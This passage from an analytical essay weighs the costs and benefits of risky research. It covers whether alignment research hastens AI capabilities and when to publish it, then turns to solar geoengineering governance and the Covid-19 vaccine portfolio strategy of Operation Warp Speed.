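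With A and B both at 10% and C at 10, the harm is a tenth of the benefit. But if B is 100%, the harm equals the benefit. B may be low for most projects and very high for the few that turn into products. Ngo's history suggests that safety researchers have worked on a disproportionate number of those few.

The value of C is the other weak point. Some alignment work may have to be done in sequence, with each step depending on the last. Suppose solving the problem takes 900 person-years of work that many people can share, and also a chain of steps that takes 25 years however many people help. By a simple count of effort, a project that completes 50 of the shared person-years and brings AGI forward by six months does far more for alignment than for capabilities. It may still do harm, because it leaves six months less for the chain of steps, and adding staff can speed up only the shared work.

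### Whether to publish the results

It may be better not to publish the results of a worthwhile project. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* examines when publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than those trying to prevent misuse. This depends largely on whether good defences exist and whether others would soon make the same discovery. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, who can then fix them, but the paper warns against assuming that AI research works the same way.

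Suppose that if safety researchers stopped publishing, they would no longer speed up capabilities, but safety progress would halve because they couldn't build on one another's work. With the first set of numbers in the rough calculation, secrecy would prevent a harm a tenth as large as the benefit but destroy half of the benefit. With B at 100%, secrecy would be worthwhile. So most safety research should be public, and the hard part is spotting the exceptions before they are published.

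*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious people. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. *Epistemic Norms* goes further and proposes four levels of disclosure, which give researchers options between telling everyone and telling nobody. Both suggestions would take little effort to follow, but they rely on researchers to judge their own work, which can easily go wrong, as the WebGPT case shows.

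*On closed-door AI safety research* notes that companies may also withhold safety results because publishing them would give competitors a free improvement. The Anthropic researcher admitted that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and colleagues would object to sharing it. To test his motives, he asked whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have the result. If so, the work probably isn't just a way of helping one company win.

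Secrecy can therefore be bad for safety, because the company that did the research still gets the commercial benefit while its rivals build less safe models. MIRI's undisclosed research didn't speed anyone up, but nobody learned anything from it.

### Leaving the work to less careful people

Some critics want safety-minded people to avoid any research that might speed up AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects several such appeals, including one from Soares, who calls advancing AI capabilities highly antisocial. The main objection to this advice is that only careful people will follow it.

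Suppose a team's work at an AI company adds 0.04 points to the chance of survival but brings extinction forward by a week, which is as bad as losing 0.05 points. Taken alone, the work does slightly more harm than good. But if the team refuses, the company may hire others who bring extinction forward just as much and add only 0.01 points. The team should then refuse only if the chance of being replaced is below about one in four.

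This is a good reason not to refuse all research with side effects, but it is also what people tell themselves when they want an exciting, well-paid job. Ngo compares them to investors who know the market is in a bubble and are sure they will sell in time. An outside funder, who gains nothing from the job, is better placed than the applicant to estimate the chance of replacement.

The companies that most need safety research may ignore it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (2026) argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead. Its author thinks the weakest premise is that safeguards slow companies down. Gleave, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, wants safety techniques that work well enough to become a competitive advantage, because the world is only as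 safe as its least safe model.

RLHF met Gleave's standard better than almost any other safety technique, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted it though no law required them to. It is also the critics' main example of safety research doing harm. The safety techniques that spread most easily are those that make AI more profitable, so they are also the most likely to hasten its development. Regulation can spread safeguards that no company would choose to pay for, but a funder who expects no regulation has to choose between techniques that may hasten AI and techniques that few companies will adopt.

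Researchers who hold back ideas get little reward for it. A member of a Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems told Ngo that, in early 2023, the group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem in writing. It published none of them and turned to other research. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Funders can't easily reward such restraint, because anyone can claim to have withheld a brilliant idea. One reader suggested that researchers post a coded fingerprint of each idea and reveal the idea once others have found it. Another had considered this but decided that proving an idea was any good would take too much work.

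## Solar geoengineering: research on a last resort

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Scientists have discussed it for decades as a last resort against climate change, but still disagree about whether anyone should study it. Those in favour say that the steady work of cutting greenhouse gas emissions is failing. Opponents say that a speculative remedy will weaken that work, and that whoever is most confident in the remedy will use it without asking anyone else.

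### How particles cool the planet

The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed that such particles can cool the Earth temporarily. It threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, which formed tiny reflective droplets there, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5 °C cooler the following year.

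The particles have to be that high because they last much longer there. Rain removes sulphate particles near the ground within about a week, but in the stratosphere they stay up for one or two years. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen gave these figures in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the essay that made the subject respectable. He estimated that offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take a permanent layer containing 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur. At his price of $25 billion per million tonnes, replenishing it would cost roughly $65 billion to $130 billion a year.

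The technique has drawbacks. Pinatubo destroyed about 2.5% of the world's ozone, and nobody knows exactly how a permanent layer would affect monsoons and harvests. It would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying.

The most alarming hazard comes from stopping the spraying. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* describes "termination shock", in which the warming masked by the particles returns so fast that it could threaten life on Earth. Crutzen saw how quickly the effect fades as an advantage, because if the particles had bad side effects, people could stop spraying and the atmosphere would recover within a few years.

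Both can be right, because stopping is more dangerous the more warming the particles are offsetting. Suppose half of that warming returns within five years of stopping. If the particles were offsetting 1 °C, the planet would warm at 1 °C a decade, five times the rate that Crutzen treated as the tolerable limit. If they were offsetting 0.1 °C, stopping would add only 0.1 °C a decade.

### Crutzen's argument from failure

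Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, doubted until about 2004 that solar geoengineering was a good idea. He told the journalist Stafford that "desperation" over the lack of action on emissions had changed his mind (*Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, 2006).

Crutzen's essay begins with a dilemma about air pollution. Particles from burning fossil fuels kill more than 500,000 people a year, but they also reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. Cleaning up the air would save those lives but make the planet hotter. The best solution was to cut greenhouse gases, but stabilising carbon dioxide required cutting emissions by 60% to 80%, and they were still rising. Crutzen called the efforts so far "grossly unsuccessful" and the hope that they would be enough "a pious wish". He concluded that research on cooling the planet should no longer be taboo.

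Crutzen's argument has the same starting point as the 2026 proposal on AI safety, but he asked for much less. He still regarded emission cuts as the main priority and didn't want to take anything away from them. He wanted computer modelling first and then, if the results were good, small tests in the atmosphere. He would have used the method only if it had proven net benefits, and particularly if the climate was warming rapidly.

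His pessimism was also about politics. He thought emission cuts would work if governments made them. But a cooling programme would also need governments, which would have to agree on a temperature and keep the programme going for decades. People who despair of international cooperation should therefore expect the same problem with this remedy.

The S-shaped success curve from the first section doesn't fit climate change very well, either. Unlike the debtor in the casino, the world is much better off missing its target by a little than by a lot. If damage grows with the square of the warming, preventing a tenth of a degree is worth about 50% more when the world is heading for 3 °C than when it is heading for 2 °C, so steady risk reduction becomes more valuable as the outlook worsens. The S-curve may be a better guide for parts of the climate system that may have thresholds, such as an ice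 sheet that can't recover once enough of it has melted.

Twenty years later, Crutzen's pessimism has mostly held up. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5 °C is out of reach. Joshua Elliott, whose climate initiative at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised an October 2026 summit on intervening in the climate, said it was increasingly clear that "we are screwed". Global emissions may have passed their peak, as O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026) notes, but they aren't falling fast enough.

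The UN Environment Programme agrees with Elliott about the target but not the remedy. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the agency finds current evidence doesn't support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. As with Thornley's mugger, a gloomy forecast isn't evidence that geoengineering works.

David Keith of the University of Chicago, one of the field's best-known scientists, is more confident. He told a New York panel in September 2026 that people had been looking for serious new risks for 25 years and had found "no showstoppers" (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). He thinks the harms look small compared with the benefits. But he was talking about a fairly small amount of cooling, balanced between the two hemispheres, and countries that couldn't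 agree on emissions might not stick to that design. He also acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance.

### A balloon that never flew

Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. They planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material from a balloon, far too little to affect the climate, and measure how the particles spread to improve computer models.

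The first flight, planned for Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021, was only meant to test the equipment. Environmental groups and the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region, objected to the plan and to the lack of consultation. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flights until after a proper public discussion, and the research team agreed. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, who led it, said it was time to try other lines of research. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) advised Harvard to consult local people thoroughly before any future launch.

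The campaign organisation ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. The flight would have released only a kilogram or two of chalk, but opponents objected mainly to the deployment it might lead to. If an experiment's purpose is to help make deployment possible, people who think deployment would be a disaster have good reason to oppose it at the start, when it is easiest to stop. Supporters can answer that the flight might equally have shown that the method works less well than the models predict.

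Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, which would end public funding for developing the technology and ban outdoor experiments. After an American start-up released balloons in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government said it would prohibit solar geoengineering. Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans.

By contrast, Britain's ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, has put £56.8 million into a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. This made it the field's largest single funder, according to the information service SRM360. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, the programme's director, Symes (2026), gave a version of Crutzen's argument, writing that current policies would lead to at least 2.8 °C of warming, so the risks of research have to be weighed against the risks of that much heat. He also thought that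 without independent evidence, somebody might deploy the technology without proper public debate.

By April 2026 ARIA was supporting 22 projects, most of them indoors or about governance. Five involve outdoor experiments. One team was pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada to thicken it, and another was continuing work on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. The other three were still looking for sites. Each of them has to consult local people and publish an independent assessment of its environmental and legal effects before an oversight committee examines the plan. The committee can criticise ARIA in public, but ARIA takes the final decision, according to its *Oversight and governance*. These rules seem to answer most of the complaints about how SCoPEx treated people, but they can't satisfy anyone who objects to the research itself.

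### Companies that want to sell cooling

Private firms have moved faster. Make Sunsets, the start-up that provoked Mexico, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. When the US Environmental Protection Agency looked into it, the company had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes into the stratosphere, roughly a 200-millionth of what Pinatubo released. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, found that the company was still operating in December, with 13 months of cash left.

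Stardust Solutions is a much more serious business. Two of its founders worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. It has raised $75 million and hopes to sell governments a complete system of particles, aircraft dispersal and monitoring, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its particles contain silica instead of sulphur, and one version has a core of calcium carbonate. The company estimates that a million tonnes of particles a year would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C and cost around $10 billion a year.

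Stardust's critics include people who want more research. In Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026), Keith accuses the company of greatly exaggerating how confident anyone can be that its particles are safer than sulphur, and says that secret technology and the profit motive conflict with the openness this research needs. On the first point, Stardust can reasonably answer that sulphur damages ozone and contributes to acid rain, so a better material would be worth having. The second point is harder to answer, because investors who have paid for a product will want somebody to use it, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

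### Does a possible rescue weaken emission cuts?

The oldest objection to this research is that people will do less about climate change if they expect geoengineering to rescue them. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist, told O'Callaghan that this was one reason the subject had been taboo for so long. Crutzen warned that nobody should use his idea to justify inadequate climate policies.

Even a small effect could make the research harmful. If the research has a 10% chance of leading to safe, well-run cooling of 0.5 °C, its expected cooling is 0.05 °C. It does net harm if the prospect of cooling makes governments relax enough to add more than 0.05 °C of warming, which is less than 2% of the 2.8 °C that Symes expects. The real limit is lower, because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries and the particles need replacing every year or two.

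Several experiments have tested the objection that people who learn about solar geoengineering will relax about cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had first read about aerosol injection paid for more offsets than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw the technology as a threat. This is fairly good evidence against the objection, because the experiment measured what people did with money and not just what they said.

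If the German explanation is right and people cut emissions because geoengineering frightens them, research that makes it look safe might have the opposite effect. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki, Dana and colleagues, 2019), an American experiment, found some signs of this. It gave people different descriptions of geoengineering, and those who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a small part of the solution didn't reduce support, but describing it as disastrous did, which is hard to reconcile with the German explanation.

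Neither experiment shows much about governments, which make the most important decisions. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) studied something a little closer to government decisions in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*. Groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player acted as a policymaker and decided whether to use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and therefore avoided geoengineering, even though using it would have left everyone better off.

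On this evidence, learning about geoengineering doesn't generally make ordinary people give up on emission cuts, and fear of that effect can do harm. The evidence is much less reassuring about a finance minister who wants to postpone a carbon tax, or an oil company looking for an argument against cuts, because they would benefit from believing in a rescue in a way that the players in these experiments mostly didn't.

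### The most optimistic actor decides

One country could cool the planet even if nearly everyone else agreed it was a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each release sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the world by almost 1 °C.

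Suppose twenty actors, all well-meaning and equally good at judging, each estimate the value of a project with some error. If any of them can act alone, the one with the highest estimate decides whether the project goes ahead, and that estimate is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The optimizer's curse is similar, but it arises when one judge estimates the value of many projects and picks the one that looks best.

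Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it does harm, and the errors follow a normal curve with a spread of 1. One actor will mistakenly think the project worthwhile if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N independent actors makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^N,

which comes to 82% for ten actors and 97% for twenty.

One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. But this takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterwards. In some cases, such as a dangerous discovery in biology, they disagree about whether to share the information.

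Actors who can't talk to each other can each require a higher estimate before going ahead. Each should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has evaluated and rejected it. If all ten go ahead only when their estimate is above 1, the chance of a mistake falls from 82% to 21%. They would lose little, since a project with a true value of 0.5 would still go ahead about 97% of the time. But the rule depends on nearly everyone following it. If only one of the ten does, the chance of a mistake is still 79%.

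A majority vote lowers the chance of error further, to about 0.2% in this example. Countries would have to agree on who votes. If only those able to cool the planet take part, they may impose the result on billions of people who had no vote. A country could also join the vote while intending to go ahead whatever the outcome.

The main drawback of all these remedies is that they also stop people who are right when everyone else is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have kept quiet. They admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They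 also think earlier societies were probably far too deferential, so the curse pushed them in a useful direction.

The curse also works in reverse when any one group can block a project. If a harmless, useful experiment has a true value of 1 and ten groups can each veto it, there is an 82% chance that at least one will do so by mistake. Supporters of SCoPEx could say this happened to them. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Saami had a claim to be asked about an experiment over their own land, even if they misjudged its value to the common good.

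The 82% is probably too high for cooling the planet. Countries would rely on many of the same climate models, so their errors would be similar. If the errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would be 16% regardless of the number of countries. Cooling the planet also takes years of visible effort, unlike leaking a document, so other countries would have time to object. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) concluded that rogue players were unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

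The model also leaves out self-interest, which makes the problem worse. A country suffering from deadly heat might deploy solar geoengineering even if it knew that the world as a whole would lose. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage.

### Where research ends and deployment begins

Research eases the curse by making estimates more accurate, so fewer actors will misjudge a harmful project. But it can also worsen the curse by making the technology cheaper and easier, so more actors will be able to use it. The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead with a project whose true value is −1.

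| Actors able to go ahead | Errors with a spread of 1 | Errors with a spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

If research halves the errors but raises the number of actors from three to twenty, the risk falls only from 40% to 37%. Halving the errors alone cuts it to 7%, while adding the actors alone raises it to 97%. So it makes little sense to be for or against geoengineering research in general. Some ARIA teams study how volcanic eruptions affect rainfall and the people living nearby, which mostly reduces errors. Developing aircraft and particles for sale mostly adds actors, even if each customer is a respectable government.

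The two kinds are hard to keep apart at larger scales. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, objects that small tests can't show how the whole planet would respond. The last stage of research would therefore be deployment. Suppose global temperature varies by 0.1 °C from year to year for other reasons. Scientists could detect a test that cooled the planet by 0.5 °C within about a year. If it cooled the planet by only 0.1 °C, they would need about 16 years of measurements before it started and 16 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Rainfall in a single region varies far more, so detecting a change in it would take longer still.

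Governments might find that ambiguity useful. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulated crises in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. None of the three groups agreed on rules for aerosol injection. Players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room. Role-play differs from diplomacy, and three exercises are a small sample, but there is little reason to think real negotiations would be easier.

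The research is easy to stop before it succeeds. SCoPEx ended with a university announcement, and ARIA's leaders cancelled part of their AI programme in much the same way. Once a method works, people will still know how to use it after a funder withdraws. Companies will own the equipment, and some governments may have come to rely on having the method available. If deployment has begun and is masking a lot of warming, even its opponents will have a reason to continue it, because stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock.

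This is the best argument for refusing to start, but a refusal binds only those who accept it. Make Sunsets launched its balloons and Stardust was founded while SCoPEx was stalled, and neither needed a university's approval. Nobody knows whether a successful Harvard programme would have discouraged them or given them better ideas. If careful researchers withdraw, though, governments in an emergency may have little information except what companies selling geoengineering tell them.

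A funder who finds both arguments convincing can still fund work that would be useful even if nobody ever cools the planet. In 2026 the European Union launched a €35 million tender for research on how to detect an intervention, trace it to its source and measure its effects. Better detection makes it harder to act secretly and easier to check an accusation, without giving anyone a new way to cool the Earth.

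## Covid-19 vaccines: paying for many uncertain candidates at once

Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest case of governments paying for unproven technology during a catastrophe and getting what they needed. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that in January 2021 the disease was killing 300,000 people a month and reducing world output by about $500 billion a month. By then, Americans were receiving two vaccines made with messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before.

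### Decades of doubtful research

A messenger-RNA vaccine carries instructions for making one protein from a virus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers can target a new virus by changing the instructions, so they can design a vaccine quickly.

For years, few funders thought messenger RNA would work. It breaks down easily and tended to cause inflammation. The biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants to study it in the 1990s, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. In 2005, she and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the building blocks of messenger RNA avoided much of the inflammation. They shared a Nobel Prize for this in 2023.

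DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, was an early backer of Moderna. In 2013 it gave the young company a $0.7 million "seedling" grant and later up to $24.6 million more, as GEN's *Moderna Therapeutics Scores Up to $25M DARPA Grant* reported. Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs* called the technology "one of the wilder ideas in biotechnology". According to Moderna (2013), the grant was for drugs that would make patients produce antibodies against known and unknown infections. Moderna also used DARPA's money to work on Zika and chikungunya vaccines. BARDA, the US government's biodefence agency, then put $8 million into the Zika vaccine, with the possibility of up to $125 million, according to Moderna (2016). None of these products had reached the market when Covid-19 appeared, but Moderna had learned how to design and make them.

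DARPA deserves only part of the credit for the vaccine. AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million in 2013, about ten times as much as DARPA had, and Pfizer's German partner BioNTech developed its own messenger-RNA technology. DARPA had also backed another German company, CureVac, whose Covid-19 vaccine was only 48% effective in its final trial, possibly because it didn't use Karikó and Weissman's alteration to messenger RNA.

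The early grants were long shots, and they had years to produce results before anyone needed them. If the same virus had appeared in 2014, the grants would have come too late to help.

### Operation Warp Speed

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within hours of the virus's genetic sequence becoming widely known on 10 January 2020, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). It began making the vaccine five days later. The US authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after that, and testing and manufacturing took up most of that time.

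The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to shorten that wait. The goal was 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, describes how officials chose the candidates. Each needed strong results from animals or early human trials, the ability to start large trials between July and November 2020, and a credible plan for its makers to produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

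Officials wanted projects that might well fail but would give an answer within months, so their criteria ruled out blue-sky research. They picked six candidates on three platforms, general methods that developers can adapt to different viruses.

| Candidate | Platform | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Messenger RNA | US regulators authorised it in December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | US regulators authorised it in December 2020 |
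| Janssen | Harmless virus carrying a gene | US regulators authorised it in February 2021 and restricted it in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus carrying a gene | Many other countries used it, but the US never authorised it |
| Novavax | Purified protein | US regulators authorised it in July 2022, after manufacturing problems |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified protein | It produced a weak response in older people, and a revised version reached Europe in late 2022 |

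Of the three platforms, only purified protein had a long record of licensed vaccines, and both of its candidates came late. A funder who had backed only proven technology would have left Americans without a vaccine until 2022.

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines, less than the world economy was losing in a day. Companies began large-scale production while the trials were still running, and in several cases the government agreed to bear the loss if the vaccine failed. Pfizer, however, built its factories at its own risk, with only a promise that the government would buy the doses, so its vaccine, the first to be authorised, depended less on the programme than most of the others did. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, far short of the goal of 300 million.

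The trials gave unusually clear results. Pfizer and BioNTech gave the vaccine to half of about 43,000 people and a placebo to the other half. Of the 170 who fell ill with Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore 1 − 8/162, or 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, 185 of those who fell ill had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine, which gives an efficacy of 94%.

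### When one success is enough

A country needs only one good vaccine, and a failed candidate doesn't make a successful one any worse. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of success and the candidates succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of N candidates works is

1 − 0.8^N.

If each vaccine candidate has a 20% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five candidates and 89% with ten. A funder who backs many candidates can therefore be fairly confident of getting a vaccine, even though each candidate will probably fail.

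Weitzman's search rule is to try projects one at a time, which saves money if nobody is in a hurry. Suppose a candidate costs $2 billion and takes a year to test. Testing up to ten in turn and stopping at the first success would take about four and a half years and cost $9 billion on average. Testing all ten at once would take one year and cost $20 billion. In a pandemic like Covid-19, saving about three and a half years is well worth the extra $11 billion.

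The arithmetic is much less favourable if the candidates can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no vaccine can work against the virus. For each candidate to have the same 20% chance overall, it must have a 28.6% chance in the cases where a vaccine is possible. The chance of at least one success is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.714^N).

| Candidates | Independent | 30% chance that no vaccine can work |
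|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 89% | 68% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% |

Going from ten candidates to twenty adds ten percentage points in the middle column but only two in the last, where the chance of success can't exceed 70% however many candidates are funded. HIV shows that the danger of every candidate failing is real. *Benchmarking open-source tools* notes that more than four decades of research and many billions of dollars have produced no approved HIV vaccine.

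The six American candidates used three different platforms, but all of them taught the immune system to recognise the same target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed.

### When the effects add up

Spreading money over many projects can have the opposite effect when their results add up. The first section's coin flip, which moves the log-odds of survival, x, up or down by 2, raises the average chance of survival from 1.8% to 6.1% when x starts at −4.

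Now suppose the funder splits the same money among a hundred independent projects, each of which moves x up or down by 0.02. The gains and losses largely cancel, so x typically moves by only about 0.2 in total, and the average chance of survival stays at about 1.8%. Splitting the money this way removes the gamble that a pessimist wanted.

This doesn't happen if each project could produce the whole leap alone. A hundred projects that each have a one in a thousand chance of adding 4 to x still have nearly a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. So before funding a portfolio of long shots, a funder needs to know whether one success would provide most of the benefit. One successful vaccine would, but research that makes many small contributions to a common stock of knowledge is closer to the hundred coin flips.

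### How many candidates were worth buying?

Ahuja and colleagues tried to work out the best portfolio of candidates in 2020, while several of them were advising governments. In their model, a candidate must meet four conditions. A vaccine against the virus must be possible, the platform must work, the narrower type of vaccine within that platform must work, and the candidate itself must succeed, which includes being produced quickly on a large scale.

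For a messenger-RNA vaccine already in final trials in August 2020, their estimates give

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 21.6%.

A similar candidate on an established platform had a 28.8% chance of success. Even so, the messenger-RNA vaccine could be just as good a purchase for a country that already had an established-type candidate. Two candidates of the same established type would have had a 43.2% chance of producing at least one success. Replacing the second with a messenger-RNA candidate would have raised that chance to 43.5%, because the two would have shared fewer causes of failure.

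Under the model, six candidates in final trials, two on each of the programme's three platforms, would have a 74% chance of at least one success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance would be 84%. Several candidates were still at an earlier stage that August, so by these estimates the actual chance that all would fail was probably higher than one in four.

The best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates, with enough capacity for 462 million courses a month (a course is all the doses one person needs). Ahuja and colleagues expected only 98 million of those to be usable. Buying more capacity than the country could use makes sense if most of it will probably be unusable. The capacity would have cost about $170 per American and brought expected benefits of about $920.

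Half the budget would have paid for 18 candidates and provided 84% of the benefit. The second half was still worth spending, since it added about $150 of benefit per person for $85. Poorer countries had less output to protect, so in the model, their best choice was to buy fewer candidates and stick to those most likely to succeed. Chile's best portfolio had 12 candidates, and those of low-income countries averaged about one.

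These numbers depend on debatable assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that early investment would bring vaccination forward by three months, and that the capacity to make one course a year would cost $10. They also assumed that better treatment and other measures would already have removed half of the pandemic's harm, which they later called too optimistic. If capacity costs $40 instead of $10, the best American portfolio shrinks to 12 candidates. If similar candidates are more likely to fail together, it grows to 30, because the buyer tries more types. All of these portfolios have at least twice as many candidates as the six the government chose.

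The economists who gave this advice estimated that following it would have let the US finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, for an extra benefit of $167 billion. The world would have gained $1.14 trillion. These estimates rest on many of the same assumptions as the advice, but the gains are so large that the basic conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists, recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that they had urged rich countries to spend $100 billion or more and met "sticker shock" everywhere.

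The results of 2020 were also better than Ahuja and colleagues' model had predicted. By January 2021, only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed. The researchers admit that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the candidates' chances of success or how strongly those chances were correlated, and one pandemic doesn't provide enough evidence to determine which.

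### Paying before the results are in

A government can offer companies a reward for success, or it can pay for their factories in advance. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion. A company with a 50% chance of success will build one for a reward of $2 billion, but a company with a 20% chance needs $5 billion. A government that can't tell them apart has to offer both $5 billion to get both factories built, and will pay out $3.5 billion on average. Paying for both factories in advance costs only $2 billion.

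Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay most of the cost in advance. They wanted companies to pay some of it, because otherwise even companies with no realistic chance of success would apply. They also wanted some reward for success, so that companies would work quickly.

This works for factories because a buyer can see whether a factory exists and roughly what it should cost. Ahuja and colleagues note that the costs of early research are harder to estimate, and that it is harder to judge which companies deserve support. For a difficult research problem, they think a reward for success can be better, because it attracts only companies that expect to solve it.

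### Risking money before patients

Operation Warp Speed took large risks with money and much smaller ones with people's health. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government could throw away the doses before anyone outside the trials had received one.

Vaccine trials normally have three stages. The first tests safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, the second involves up to a few hundred people and the third involves thousands. The American programme overlapped these stages. One company reviewed its mid-stage results in three weeks instead of the usual six months, and at least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. But GAO found that all six gathered early safety data from small groups before moving on to large ones.

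Testing in stages caught problems early. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland, but the developers abandoned it after its first human trial showed that recipients could falsely test positive for HIV. Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021 because early trials showed weak immune responses. These failures used up money and effort but did not harm the public.

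Larger trials can detect rarer harms. Suppose a vaccine seriously harms one recipient in 1,000. In a first-stage trial with 100 recipients, there is a 90% chance that none would be harmed. In a final trial with 15,000 recipients, about 15 would be harmed on average. Giving the vaccine to 100 million people without that final trial would harm 100,000 of them.

Trials can still miss rarer problems. After the Pfizer vaccine came into use, American monitoring found about 11 cases of a severe allergic reaction per million doses. A trial with 22,000 recipients would probably have had none. Most of these reactions began within 15 minutes, so clinics could watch people for that long and treat any who reacted.

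Waiting for the trials also did harm, since people were dying every month. But skipping the wait could have prevented only some of those deaths, because few doses were available in the summer of 2020. Building the factories during the trials made the delay in vaccination much shorter than it would otherwise have been.

### Hydroxychloroquine

In early 2020, doctors around the world gave Covid-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had slowed the virus in laboratory dishes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use in hospitals that March. President Trump encouraged people to take it, asking what they had to lose.

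Patients had quite a lot to lose from taking an untested drug. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 75% of the hospital patients who received only the usual care were still alive after 28 days. Under the break-even condition for harm, an untested drug is worth giving to such patients only if it is at least three times as likely to save someone who would have died as to kill someone who would have lived.

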